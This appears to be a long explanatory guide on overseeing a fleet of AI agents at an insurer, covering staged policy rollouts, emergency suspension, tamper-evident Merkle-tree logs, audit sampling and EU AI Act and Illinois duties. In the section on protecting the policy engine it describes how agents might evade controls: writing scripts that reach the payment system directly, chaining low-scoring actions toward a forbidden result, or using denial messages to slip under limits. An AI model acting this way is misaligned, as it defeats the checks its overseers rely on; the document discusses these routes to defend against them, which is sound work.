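The next step is to run the rule on live requests and record what it would do, without letting it hold any of them. According to AWS, each rule in its engine is either ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY, and the engine evaluates both kinds on every request but enforces only the active ones. AWS's *API GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* also describes a LOG_ONLY setting for a whole gateway.

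AWS allows a request only if an active rule permits it, so if the insurer switched an existing permission to LOG_ONLY, its agents would immediately lose that permission. Switching an existing ban to LOG_ONLY would immediately stop AWS from enforcing it. The insurer can safely test a stricter version by leaving the old rule active and adding the new restriction as LOG_ONLY.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a similar practice at a company gateway that handles traffic to several model suppliers. New controls start in a small pilot or in shadow mode, which shows their effects without blocking anything. Administrators can also test a draft rule against current usage. If they enable a limit without these steps, it counts usage from earlier in the same period, so it may block people at once. At the insurer, a daily payment limit of £20,000 introduced at 3 p.m. would immediately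 stop an agent that had already paid out £25,000 that day.

There is some evidence that silent trials find faults that earlier tests miss. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), shadow deployment caught 40% of the detected regressions in updated components, including every case of unstable retries. That study covered upgrades to embodied agents, such as robots, and didn't test rule changes.

If the silent trial holds about 20 payments a day, as the replay predicted, the insurer can start enforcing the rule on a small share of claims. Software companies routinely release updates this way and call it a canary release. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends the same order for scheduling policies: a silent trial, then one project or pool of machines, then the whole fleet. Kaptein and colleagues assume that a rule change reaches every agent at once, so the insurer would have to write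 the limit into the rule itself, for example by applying it only to claims whose numbers end in certain digits. It is better to select claims at random than to select agents, because different agents may handle different work.

A 5% release would cover 1,400 payments in two weeks and hold about 14 of them. That is enough to reveal a broken approval screen, but too few to measure the rule's effect. A 25% release would hold about 70 in the same period.

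The insurer should compare those 70 payments with similar ones, because across all claims the overall success rate would fall by only one percentage point even if none of the 70 reached the customer. For the comparison, the silent version can keep running on the other 75% of claims, where it will flag about 210 payments without holding them. Suppose 80% of the held payments and 93% of those only flagged reach customers within a week. The difference is 13 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 23, so the rule is probably delaying legitimate payments. The insurer could add staff to the approval queue before extending the rule.

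An operator should decide what results are acceptable before trialling a rule change, and someone other than the rule's author should judge them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulated how a biased evaluator affects decisions to adopt updates. With the largest bias tested, a simple acceptance rule led to harm in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, while the paper's stricter rule led to harm in none. The stricter rule was slower to recognise good updates when samples were small.

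### Full release and rollback

During a wider release, some parts of the system may still be using the old rule. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes a gateway in which each copy of the enforcement software regularly checks for a new revision of the rules. The administrators' interface shows the saved revision separately from the one in force. If a copy can't load the new revision, it keeps using the last one that worked. This prevents an outage, but an urgent security rule with an error in it may never take effect, so somebody has to confirm that the revision in force has changed.

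Each trace should therefore record the version that the engine actually applied, and the insurer's denial rates need new baselines from that point.

A release plan needs conditions for returning to the previous version. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, suggests automatic triggers such as alerts about leaked data or an unusual pattern of tool calls. It takes this idea from continuous delivery, the practice of releasing ordinary software in small, frequent updates. The insurer, for example, might automatically restore the previous version of the payment rule if the new one holds more than 60 payments in a day, three times the expected number.

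Restoring the old rule doesn't undo what happened under the new one. Held payments would still be waiting for approval, and some agents may have saved a note in memory that changed accounts need a manager's consent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends a tested recovery procedure that covers the earlier configuration, tool versions, stored memory and any steps needed to restore service. Actions in outside systems may need a correcting transaction. Restoring the old rule also reopens the weakness that prompted the new one, so the insurer might temporarily have staff handle all payments to changed accounts.

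### When the agent changes

Changes to an agent need similar treatment, even if the rules stay the same. When an owner re-registers an edited agent, the engine in Kaptein and colleagues' design repeats the checks that depend only on the registry entry. The engine compares hashes when a task starts, so an agent that rewrites its own instructions during a task could keep running until that task ends. During tasks that last hours, the insurer should repeat the comparison before high-risk actions.

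The design retires the old version as soon as the new one is registered. This conflicts with a gradual release, in which both versions have to run for a while, and makes it harder to return to the old version. The insurer could keep both versions registered during the trial, then store the old one so that staff can restore it.

Registering a change doesn't show that the new version is safe. The insurer can repeat its attack tests and also replay old tasks. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that gives a new model or prompt the tool results recorded in an earlier investigation, then compares its conclusions with the old ones. The insurer could replay 50 stored investigations to measure how often the two versions agree, without contacting any live system. If the new version calls a tool that the old one didn't use, there is no recorded result to give it,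 so the insurer should count those cases separately instead of dropping them.

### Emergency suspension and approval

A staged release takes weeks, which is too slow if agents are already sending money to an attacker. In that case, the insurer needs to suspend the agents first and correct the rules later. It could do this with AWS's engine, where a single active ban overrides every permission. A ban on all tool calls by claims agents would stop everything they do through the gateway.

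It wouldn't stop calls that take another route, or work that a claims agent had already passed to another agent. The insurer should also withdraw the agents' credentials and stop their programs. If existing credentials remained valid for five minutes, 100 agents could take about 350 more actions. Neither Kaptein and colleagues nor Tallam reports a measured time between a decision to suspend an agent and its last action, so the insurer should measure this delay in a drill.

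Suspension also interrupts tasks partway through. A customer may have received a payment without a letter, or a letter promising a payment that hasn't been made. Staff need a list of unfinished tasks, which they can compile from the traces. They should also preserve the traces for the investigation. Before the agents restart, the insurer should repeat the test that exposed the problem.

Banks commonly require one person to prepare a payment and another to approve it, a control known as maker-checker. Tallam applies it to payments that agents propose. It would also suit changes to the rules, much as software teams have a second programmer review code. The second person should see the rule as the engine will apply it, together with the results of the replay and the trial.

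An emergency may not allow time for two approvals, so the insurer could let one authorised person suspend agents or tighten a rule, but require two people to restart agents or loosen a rule. Suspending every agent in the claims department could also do serious harm, so a second person should review the decision within an hour or so. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes a system that saves each policy change and its audit record in the same database transaction, so no change can take effect unrecorded. The record shows who made the change but doesn't by itself enforce a second approval.

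### Protecting the policy engine

An attacker who can rewrite the rules doesn't need to deceive any agent. Agents should have no permission to change rules, and the people who develop them shouldn't be able to approve exceptions for them without someone else's agreement. Tallam argues that fixed rules help expose a compromised engine, because an investigator can apply the recorded rules to the recorded inputs and find decisions that don't match. This works only if the attacker can't also alter the records, so the insurer has to protect them separately from the engine.

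The engine is also a single point of failure. Kaptein and colleagues argue that if it fails, agents should stop too, at least where regulations require the controls. At the insurer, a ten-minute failure would delay about 3,500 actions. That may be acceptable for payments, but an agent that arranges emergency repairs may need a backup engine or a person ready to take over.

Agents that can run code may be able to bypass the engine, for example by writing a script that contacts the payment system directly. The most reliable defence is to make the payment system accept requests only from the gateway. Kaptein and colleagues also recommend restricting code execution or confining it to an isolated environment.

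An agent might also learn to avoid the rules without breaking into anything. Kaptein and colleagues consider this unlikely with current agents, but say that one with long-term memory and access to its own scores could find a series of low-scoring actions that together produce a forbidden result. Explaining denials creates a similar risk. *LEANGUARD* tests whether agents can use such feedback to correct their calls. An agent told that a payment exceeds the limit can ask for approval, but a hijacked agent could use the same message to choose a smaller amount. The insurer could explain denials for routine errors, such as a missing claim number, and give no reason when a rule protects money or confidential data.

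## What turns a log into audit evidence?

Audit evidence consists of records that let an independent person test a stated claim about the fleet. A log may hold millions of true entries and still not settle the claim, so it is best to write the claim first. For example, the insurer might state that a person approved in advance every payment above £1,000 that its claims agents made between July and September.

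### What the auditor needs

At 2,000 payments a day, the agents made about 184,000 payments in those 92 days. Suppose 9,200 of them were above £1,000. The auditor needs four kinds of record:

| Record | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The rule in force at each moment | Version 7 until 14 August, then version 8 | Judging a July payment by August's rule |
| The complete set of payments | The bank's list for the account the agents use | Overlooking a payment that left no trace |
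| Approvals | Approver, amount, receiving account and time | Counting approval of £1,100 as approval of £11,000 |
| Exceptions and their handling | Approval screen down for two hours on 3 September; a manager reviewed seven payments the next day | Confusing a known failure with a hidden one |

The wording of the claim needs as much care as the records. The claim would still be true if an agent split a payment into two payments of £900 to the same customer. If the insurer's rule limits the running total for each customer, the claim should refer to that total.

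### Properties of good evidence

Good evidence is attributable, meaning it identifies who acted and on whose authority. In Tallam's design, each record holds the whole chain of delegation, from the person who set the task to the agent that acted. It also holds the decision, the rule clauses behind it, whether each enforcing system carried it out, and identifiers for related records. A cryptographic signature covers all of this.

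The evidence also needs reliable times, because approval has to come before payment. If the payment system's clock is five seconds fast, an approval given three seconds after a payment will appear to come two seconds before it. The insurer can avoid relying on clocks by making each payment request include a hash of its approval record, which nobody can calculate until the approval exists.

An auditor should be able to reproduce each decision from the recorded rule and inputs, which is possible when the rules are fixed. The auditor also has to read the rule, because a badly written one produces the same wrong decision every time.

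The evidence should also come from something other than the agent. Kaptein and colleagues point out that checks inside an agent's own program can't be audited independently of the agent. If the claims agent writes "approved by the duty manager" in its trace, the auditor knows only that the agent wrote those words. A record from a separate approval system that the manager signs in to is much better evidence.

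Finally, the records must be complete and unaltered. Cryptography is very good at revealing alterations but can do little about events that were never logged.

### Hash chains

The kind of hash that identifies a registered agent can also protect a log. It is typically 32 bytes long, and a good hash function makes it practically impossible to find two different entries with the same hash. In a hash chain, each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

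h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

If someone changes the amount in entry 2, h₂ changes, and so does every later hash. An auditor who holds the last hash, called the head, can recalculate the chain and see that the result no longer matches the head. The head has to be stored where the insurer's staff can't reach it, because anyone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate the hashes from that point on.

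Checking a chain also doesn't detect that someone has cut off its end, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Tallam ran 2,000 trials that each deleted one random record from a log. Checking the chain alone detected 88.2% of the deletions and missed only deletions of the last record. Checking it against a separate signed statement of the head detected all 2,000.

The 88.2% detection rate implies that the test logs were very short, with eight or nine records each if all were the same length, so it isn't a general rate for hash chains. In a log of 500,000 entries, a random deletion would almost never hit the last one. But a real attacker wouldn't choose at random and could cut off the last hour of the log to hide a payment.

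Long chains are also awkward to check. *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* notes that few designs of this kind consider logs with billions of entries, where the entry an auditor needs may be years old. The insurer's fleet logs 46 million entries in the quarter. To connect an entry from early July to the head at the end of September, the auditor would need nearly every hash in between, about 1.5 gigabytes in total.

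### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree solves this problem by combining hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the insurer would:

1. Hash each entry to get h₁ to h₈.
2. Hash neighbouring pairs to get h₁₋₂, h₃₋₄, h₅₋₆ and h₇₋₈.
3. Hash those in pairs to get h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₈.
4. Hash the last two together to get a single value, the root.

As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, a change to any record changes the hashes above it, all the way up to the root.

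Suppose the auditor has the root and wants to confirm that entry 3 is in the log. The insurer supplies the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: h₄, h₁₋₂ and h₅₋₈. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₋₄, combines that with h₁₋₂ to get h₁₋₄, and combines that with h₅₋₈. If the result equals the root, entry 3 was in the log when the insurer calculated the root.

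Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a day's log of 500,000 entries, the proof needs about 19 hashes, because 2¹⁹ is 524,288. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 608 bytes. For the whole quarter, the proof needs 26 hashes, or 832 bytes, compared with 1.5 gigabytes for the chain.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies these proofs for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and notes that the mechanism would suit other data. The logs put one marker in front of each entry and a different one in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

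They also define a consistency proof, which shows that an earlier log forms the beginning of a later one. If the log had four entries yesterday and has eight today, yesterday's root was h₁₋₄. The insurer supplies h₅₋₈, and the auditor checks that the two hashes combine to give today's root. If someone had edited one of the first four entries overnight, the result would not match today's root. For 46 million entries, this proof needs at most 27 hashes.

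Merkle trees also make it easier to delete personal data. Tallam warns that deleting old records can make the rest of a log unverifiable unless the organisation keeps enough of the hashes. The insurer can delete a customer's letter and keep its 32-byte hash, so every other proof still works. It should add a random value to each entry before hashing it and delete that value with the letter, because the hash of a short entry can be as easy to reverse as the hash of a phone number.

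### Outside witnesses

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that whoever runs a log may be dishonest. Auditors check the log by repeatedly asking for proof that particular entries are still there and that the log is consistent with its earlier state. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, because Crosby and Wallach report that their system handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second, and the insurer's fleet produces only about six entries a second.

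Laurie and colleagues warn that these proofs don't by themselves stop a dishonest operator from showing different people different versions of a log, each of which passes every check. The insurer could show its auditor one history and its regulator another.

Outside witnesses make it much harder to present conflicting histories. A witness is an organisation that receives each new root, checks that it is consistent with the last one, and signs it with the time. Suppose the insurer uses three witnesses and the auditor accepts only roots signed by at least two of them. The auditor could then accept two conflicting histories only if at least one witness had signed both. Hourly roots total 768 bytes a day, and the witnesses never see a customer's record.

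The insurer's staff can still rewrite the newest entries until a witness signs the next root, so the interval between roots matters. The protection covers only what was logged before somebody became dishonest. An administrator who intends from the start to hide a payment can leave it out or enter a false approval, and the tree will preserve the false record.

### Reconciliation with outside records

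The way to find a missing payment is to compare the log with records that the agents and their administrators don't control. The auditor should get the list of payments directly from the bank, for every account that an agent could use, and match it to the log and the approvals by reference, amount and recipient. The comparison might look like this:

| Result | Payments above £1,000 |
|---|---|
| In the bank's list and the log, approved before payment | 9,181 |
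| In both, approved after payment | 6 |
| In both, with no approval | 9 |
| In the bank's list only | 4 |
| Total | 9,200 |

The insurer's claim is false because 15 payments lacked prior approval, and the status of another four is still unknown. The accurate statement is that 9,181 of 9,200 payments (99.8%) had prior approval, with an explanation for each of the other 19. The four payments missing from the log deserve the most attention because they may show that agents can pay without going through the policy engine, though they may also be ordinary staff transfers, which are outside the claim.

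Checking for logged payments that never reached the bank is also useful. These payments may have failed or bounced, or someone may have invented the entries.

Few other actions have a record as independent as a bank's. The insurer can check letters against the mail system's log or the printing company's invoices, and changed customer files against the database's change log. If the same administrator controls both sets of records, their agreement is weaker evidence.

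Where no outside record exists, the tool gateway can number every call in sequence, so a jump from 4,018 to 4,020 reveals a lost entry. It can also write an entry every minute, even when no agent has acted. Without these regular entries, an hour with no activity looks the same as an hour with a broken recorder. Tallam requires logs to distinguish the two, because an auditor who takes a missing record as proof that nothing happened will reach false conclusions.

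### Incomplete records

Even careful organisations lose records, and when a task passes through a supplier's agent, another company may hold some of the records. An auditor can still rule out some of what might have happened. Suppose one record of a claim is missing, but the records around it show that the agent only had permission to read files and write letters at that point. If the engine enforced those permissions, the missing step can't have been a payment.

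Tallam turns this idea into two requirements. First, the set of actions that the auditor considers possible must include everything the agents did. Second, the set must not grow as more records arrive. In a test on 1,000 synthetic workflows, the first requirement held every time.

That result is weaker than it looks, because a method that returned every action the agents had permission to take would also pass. A useful method has to rule some of those actions out. Tallam proposes measuring how closely the reconstruction fits what happened, but the published results don't include that measurement. The second result is also puzzling, because the paper reports that the reconstruction never shrank as more records became available, while its definition requires a set that narrows. The test may have counted the actions that the records confirmed, which would grow as records were added. Either way,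 it doesn't establish the second requirement as Tallam defines it.

### Telemetry as compliance records

Traccia, a platform described by Naik and colleagues, is designed to produce evidence as a by-product of running an agent. A step can carry hashes of its input and output, the agent's risk class and a label for the relevant part of the EU's AI Act, such as record-keeping or human oversight. Reviewers then record their identity, decision and any comments. The platform combines these reviews with incidents, rules and run history, and exports everything as a single JSON file with a hash.

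This could save the insurer a lot of clerical work, since the approvals and traces would arrive already linked. However, a label that links a record to a legal duty doesn't show that anyone met the duty. Naik and colleagues say the platform mostly observes and alerts at present, so a review stored in it doesn't show that a payment waited for that review. To check that, the auditor would still need the times from the payment system.

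Someone who edits the exported file can calculate a new hash for it, so the auditor needs the original hash from another source, such as a witness. The insurer should also check whether inputs and outputs are hashed before or after the software removes personal details, because an auditor who has only the redacted text can't reproduce a hash of the original.

### OSCAL

If every supplier exports evidence in its own format, the auditor of a mixed fleet has to translate all of them. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a common format for describing security controls, meaning the safeguards an organisation says it has, and the results of testing them. NIST arranges its documents in three layers:

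| Layer | Document | What the insurer would put in it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Catalog | "Payments above the limit need a person's approval" |
| Control | Profile | The controls that apply to claims agents |
| Implementation | Component definition | How the payment gateway enforces approval |
| Implementation | System security plan | How all the parts of the claims system meet the controls |
| Assessment | Assessment plan | Match the bank's list to approvals every quarter |
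| Assessment | Assessment results | 9,181 of 9,200 approved first, and 19 exceptions |
| Assessment | Plan of action and milestones | Who will close the unrecorded payment route, and by when |

The OSCAL Foundation's *Model Reference Documentation* lists an eighth document type, for mapping one set of controls to another. All eight are structured files, so software can check that nothing required is missing and compare one quarter with the next. According to NIST's *Open Security Controls Assessment Language*, automation with OSCAL can cut audits from months to minutes. That saving may apply to assembling documents, but someone will still have to find out what happened to the four missing payments.

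OSCAL wasn't designed for AI. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes 16 extra properties for it. These include the measure and threshold for a control, whether a failure should block the system or only raise a warning, the period a check covers, and the risk the control addresses. Another property records why the threshold is defensible, so the insurer would have to explain why it chose £1,000.

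The format was tried on a medical imaging system and a credit-scoring model, using software from the company where the paper's first author works. The credit model, which used data on 1,000 applicants, failed one of its five required checks because the ratio between age groups' rates of positive outcomes was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50. The software recorded the failure in OSCAL and opened an item for someone to fix it.

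The same test shows that a valid file can leave a question open. The reported gender ratio is 0.818, which passes the minimum of 0.80. But the paper also reports positive rates of 27.68% for men and 35.16% for women, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The two figures may come from different subsets of the data, but an auditor would have to ask whether they do. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues collected all this evidence while building the models. Their properties allow for checks on live systems, but the researchers leave monitoring after release to separate software, so the format is unproven for a running fleet.

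### Sampling

Software can match all 9,200 payments to approvals, but a person has to judge whether an approval made sense. If each judgment takes 15 minutes, reviewing the full set would take 2,300 hours, so the auditor reads a sample.

If the auditor picks 60 payments at random and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad approvals could still be about 5%, or almost 450 in the quarter, by the same calculation as for an attack test with no successes. A single bad approval among the 60 would raise that upper limit to nearly 8%. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the auditor would need 299 clean cases.

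The auditor has to draw the sample from the bank's list of payments, because a sample drawn from the approvals can never reveal a payment that has no approval. The auditor should also choose the sample after the witnesses have signed the roots, so that nobody can repair the chosen records first. The 60 inclusion proofs would total about 50 kilobytes.

Random samples can easily miss failures concentrated in a short period. If approvals were meaningless on one day with 100 payments, a random sample of 60 from the quarter would miss that day 52% of the time. The auditor can add cases from days with outages, rule changes or new agent versions, but should leave them out of the estimated error rate because they were chosen for being more likely to contain errors.

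### Whether the control reduced harm

A complete set of approvals shows that the control ran, but a manager who approves 300 payments in an hour may not be reading them. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer who faces a mass of information under time pressure may approve requests without examining them. The approval record should therefore include what the reviewer saw and how long the decision took. Kaptein and colleagues also note that a violation may occur before the agent asks for approval, and that an attacker could lead an agent to that point through a series of harmless-looking steps.

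The insurer can test its reviewers by planting requests they should refuse and blocking the payments in case they approve them. If it plants 40 requests with a substituted bank account and the reviewers refuse 22, the refusal rate is 55%, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 69%. The insurer's approval records could then be perfect even though its reviewers stop only about half of such frauds.

Even a high score wouldn't show that losses fell, because fraudsters might respond to the £1,000 limit by asking for £950. The insurer can measure the effect on losses by first applying the control to a random share of claims and comparing losses on those claims with losses on the rest. Serious losses are rare, so the comparison may take months. Until then, the insurer should report only that the control runs and how well it performs in tests.

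### Assurance cases and their expiry

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a main claim to supporting claims, and each of those to evidence. It makes gaps easier to see because every supporting claim needs its own evidence. For the insurer, the main claim might be that claims agents don't make payments above £1,000 without a person's informed approval.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What makes the evidence expire |
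|---|---|---|
| The rule expresses what the insurer intends | Rule text, test cases and a second person's review | A change to the rule or the policy engine |
| Every payment goes through the engine | Match with the bank's list, and attempts to pay by another route | A new tool, credential or account, or an unexplained payment |
| Approval comes before payment | Approval hashes in payment requests | The end of the quarter, or a change to the payment system |
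| Reviewers notice bad requests | Planted requests | Six months, a new approval screen or a much heavier workload |
| The records are unaltered | Witnessed roots and consistency proofs | A failed proof, a missing root or a stolen signing key |

There is little research on how long such evidence stays valid. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and related systems by their main concern, and found 105 on behaviour but only 14 on whether results stay valid over time. The imbalance is large, although one person screened the papers and the counts measure the amount of work rather than its quality. Mirto and colleagues call for fresh evidence after release but don't establish how long it generally stays valid. The six months in the table is therefore a guess, which the insurer should revise as it learns how quickly reviewers'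 performance changes.

Claims about a past period usually stay valid longer than claims about how agents behave now. If the bank's list, the approvals and the log agree for July to September, a new model in October doesn't change that result, although newly discovered records might. The new model does weaken the claim that the agents currently resist attacks, so the insurer can keep the quarterly reconciliation and repeat the attack tests.

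An agent can change the day after a test, so the test's date alone is a poor guide to whether the result is still current. If the insurer stores the registry's hash of the agent's definition with every test result, software can mark the result as out of date when the hash changes. Changes outside the definition, such as a supplier's update or a busier approval team, need separate triggers because they don't alter the hash.

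Expiry should also have a consequence, or staff will get used to relying on old evidence. If the test of reviewers lapses, the policy engine could require a second approver for every payment above £1,000 until someone retests the reviewers.

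## What do laws, standards and auditors require?

The insurer chose its own claim about payment approvals, but laws and customers also decide what it has to prove. A law binds everyone it covers, while a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Companies buy commercial certificates to reassure their customers.

Laws also differ in whom they cover. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that run high-risk AI systems as well as on those that make them. An Illinois law that requires annual audits covers only large developers of the most powerful models, so it places no duty on the insurer.

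### When an agent is high-risk in the EU

Suppose the insurer also sells policies in the EU. The AI Act's rules on logs and monitoring apply to high-risk systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so acting on its own isn't enough to make it high-risk.

An agent can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review's examples are employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex III also covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. An agent can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I.

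For the insurer's agents, the result might be:

| Agent's purpose | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Settle household water-damage claims | Probably not | Annex III doesn't list household claims |
| Decide from credit histories who may pay premiums monthly | Probably | It assesses people's credit |
| Set prices for health insurance | Yes | Annex III lists this use |
| Rank job applicants | Yes | Annex III covers recruitment |
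| Summarise meetings | No | It has no listed purpose |

An agent with a listed purpose is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. This exemption doesn't cover agents that profile people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, shortened the registration form for exempt systems. Providers still have to register these systems and document why they are exempt, and authorities can ask for that document.

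The classification of borderline cases remains uncertain. The European Commission's new classification guidelines were still a draft when the amendments came out, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses one. A company that builds a system for its own use is both, so the insurer has both sets of duties if it builds its own credit agent. If it buys the agent and uses it as the supplier intended, it is only a deployer.

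That can change without any new software, for example if the personnel department starts using the meeting summariser to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes over as its provider. The original provider then has to supply documentation, known weaknesses and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the system was not to be made high-risk. The purpose field in the agent registry therefore has legal consequences, and the insurer should check a sample of traces against it.

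### When the EU duties start

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, the date Kaptein and colleagues gave in March. The amended Act postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I. The European Union says it postponed them because technical standards and the national bodies that are supposed to check compliance were delayed.

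Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An insurer that started using a credit agent in November 2027 might never have to make it comply if it made only minor changes. But agents change often, and the amendment gives no test for whether a new model or a rewritten prompt counts as a significant change. The registry's dated versions would at least show what changed and when.

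The postponement covers Articles 12 and 19, on logs, and Article 26, on deployers' duties, but not Articles 72 and 73, on providers' monitoring and incident reports. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reporting. The rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect before then. A company that might be a provider should get legal advice before relying on this.

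### What the logs must contain

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets out, the records must help people do three things:

- identify situations in which the system may become a risk or has changed substantially,
- carry out the provider's monitoring after release,
- carry out the deployer's monitoring during use.

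Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for a credit agent. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act doesn't specify what data to record. The guide suggests drift detection as one way to meet the second purpose.

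A trace with the agent's version, tool calls, arguments and results would serve all three purposes better than a list of errors, but it may still leave out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is the paper's argument, not a ruling by a court or regulator. Even so, the insurer could easily record who reviewed a credit decision, what that person saw and whether they changed it.

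### How long to keep them

Providers under Article 19 and deployers under Article 26 must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Other laws, especially those on personal data, can change that period. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires, so that law may determine how long the insurer must keep them.

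Six months of traces from the whole fleet would take about 1.8 terabytes at the rate estimated earlier, so storage isn't the main obstacle. The limit to "logs under their control" matters more, because if a supplier runs the credit agent on its own servers and shows the insurer only the final decisions, most of the trace is outside the insurer's control. The insurer should negotiate access before it signs the contract.

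The amended Article 25 requires a provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and other components to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that make tools or components publicly available under an open-source licence are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose AI model. The July amendments also allow fines for breaches of this duty.

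The six-month minimum is too short for some uses of the fleet's records. An auditor who asks in October about a letter sent in early March could find that the insurer had already deleted the trace. Six months of records also capture only a small part of a slow drift. The denial rate in the earlier example, which rose by 1% of itself each week, would be only about 30% higher after six months. The insurer can therefore keep the dated security profiles and counts for years, since they contain little personal data, and delete most of the full traces sooner.

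A retention policy doesn't prove that anyone follows it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says mid-sized companies usually have one but often can't show that it covers a particular AI system or that anybody knows how to retrieve the logs. The insurer could test this by asking someone outside the team to find a five-month-old trace.

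### Monitoring during use

A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with enough training and authority, and monitor the system. If it has reason to think normal use may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

Under Article 26, financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law. The article doesn't extend this treatment to suspension or incident reporting, so the insurer should assume those duties still apply in full.

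Providers have a broader duty. Under *Article 72*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, they must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still complies with the Act. Some of that data may come from deployers. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This is the closest these articles come to addressing agents that fail together, and the dependency map described earlier would be a sensible starting point for that analysis. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, monitoring is also meant to reveal risks in systems that keep learning after release.

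Each provider must include a written monitoring plan in its technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. Providers that wait for the template will have little time to build a baseline.

### Serious incidents

A provider must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* gives the usual deadline as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or two days for some kinds. Within those limits, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or reasonably might have. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according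 to the European Commission's *Article 73*. That article also narrows the reporting duty for some providers that already report under equivalent EU rules.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the rules of Article 73 apply to the deployer instead. If the insurer bought its credit agent and the agent unlawfully rejects a customer because of her ethnic origin, the insurer must tell the provider at once. The provider will then need the trace to establish the cause. If personal details are missing from the trace, the two companies may not be able to establish the cause in time.

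These rules are harder to apply to discrimination across many decisions. A gap in approval rates that grows from 5 to 15 percentage points over a year has no single moment when it becomes an incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system for harmful patterns. However, Article 73 sets no threshold for reporting a gradual trend, so the insurer should choose one in advance.

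### Who checks in the EU

National authorities supervise most deployers. If a model developer sells an agent built on its own model, the EU's AI Office usually supervises that developer and receives incident reports about the agent. Exceptions include some systems from financial institutions. An insurer that uses the agent stays under national supervision unless it belongs to the same group as the developer.

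The AI Office can demand access to a system, inspect premises, appoint outside auditors and order a company to preserve data. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day the company fails to cooperate. The AI Office chooses when to use these investigative powers, so they don't amount to a regular audit.

Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves before release. The amended Act lists the types of system that outside assessors can seek authorisation to assess, and biometric systems are the only ones from Annex III. The list also includes a technology code that mentions "Agentic AI", but this code describes an assessor's expertise and doesn't require agents to be assessed.

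### Illinois and the large developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in 2026. It is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models must be audited if they and their affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. An insurer of that size isn't covered if it only uses models that others trained.

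From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the unredacted versions of published documents and whatever else the audit reasonably requires, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

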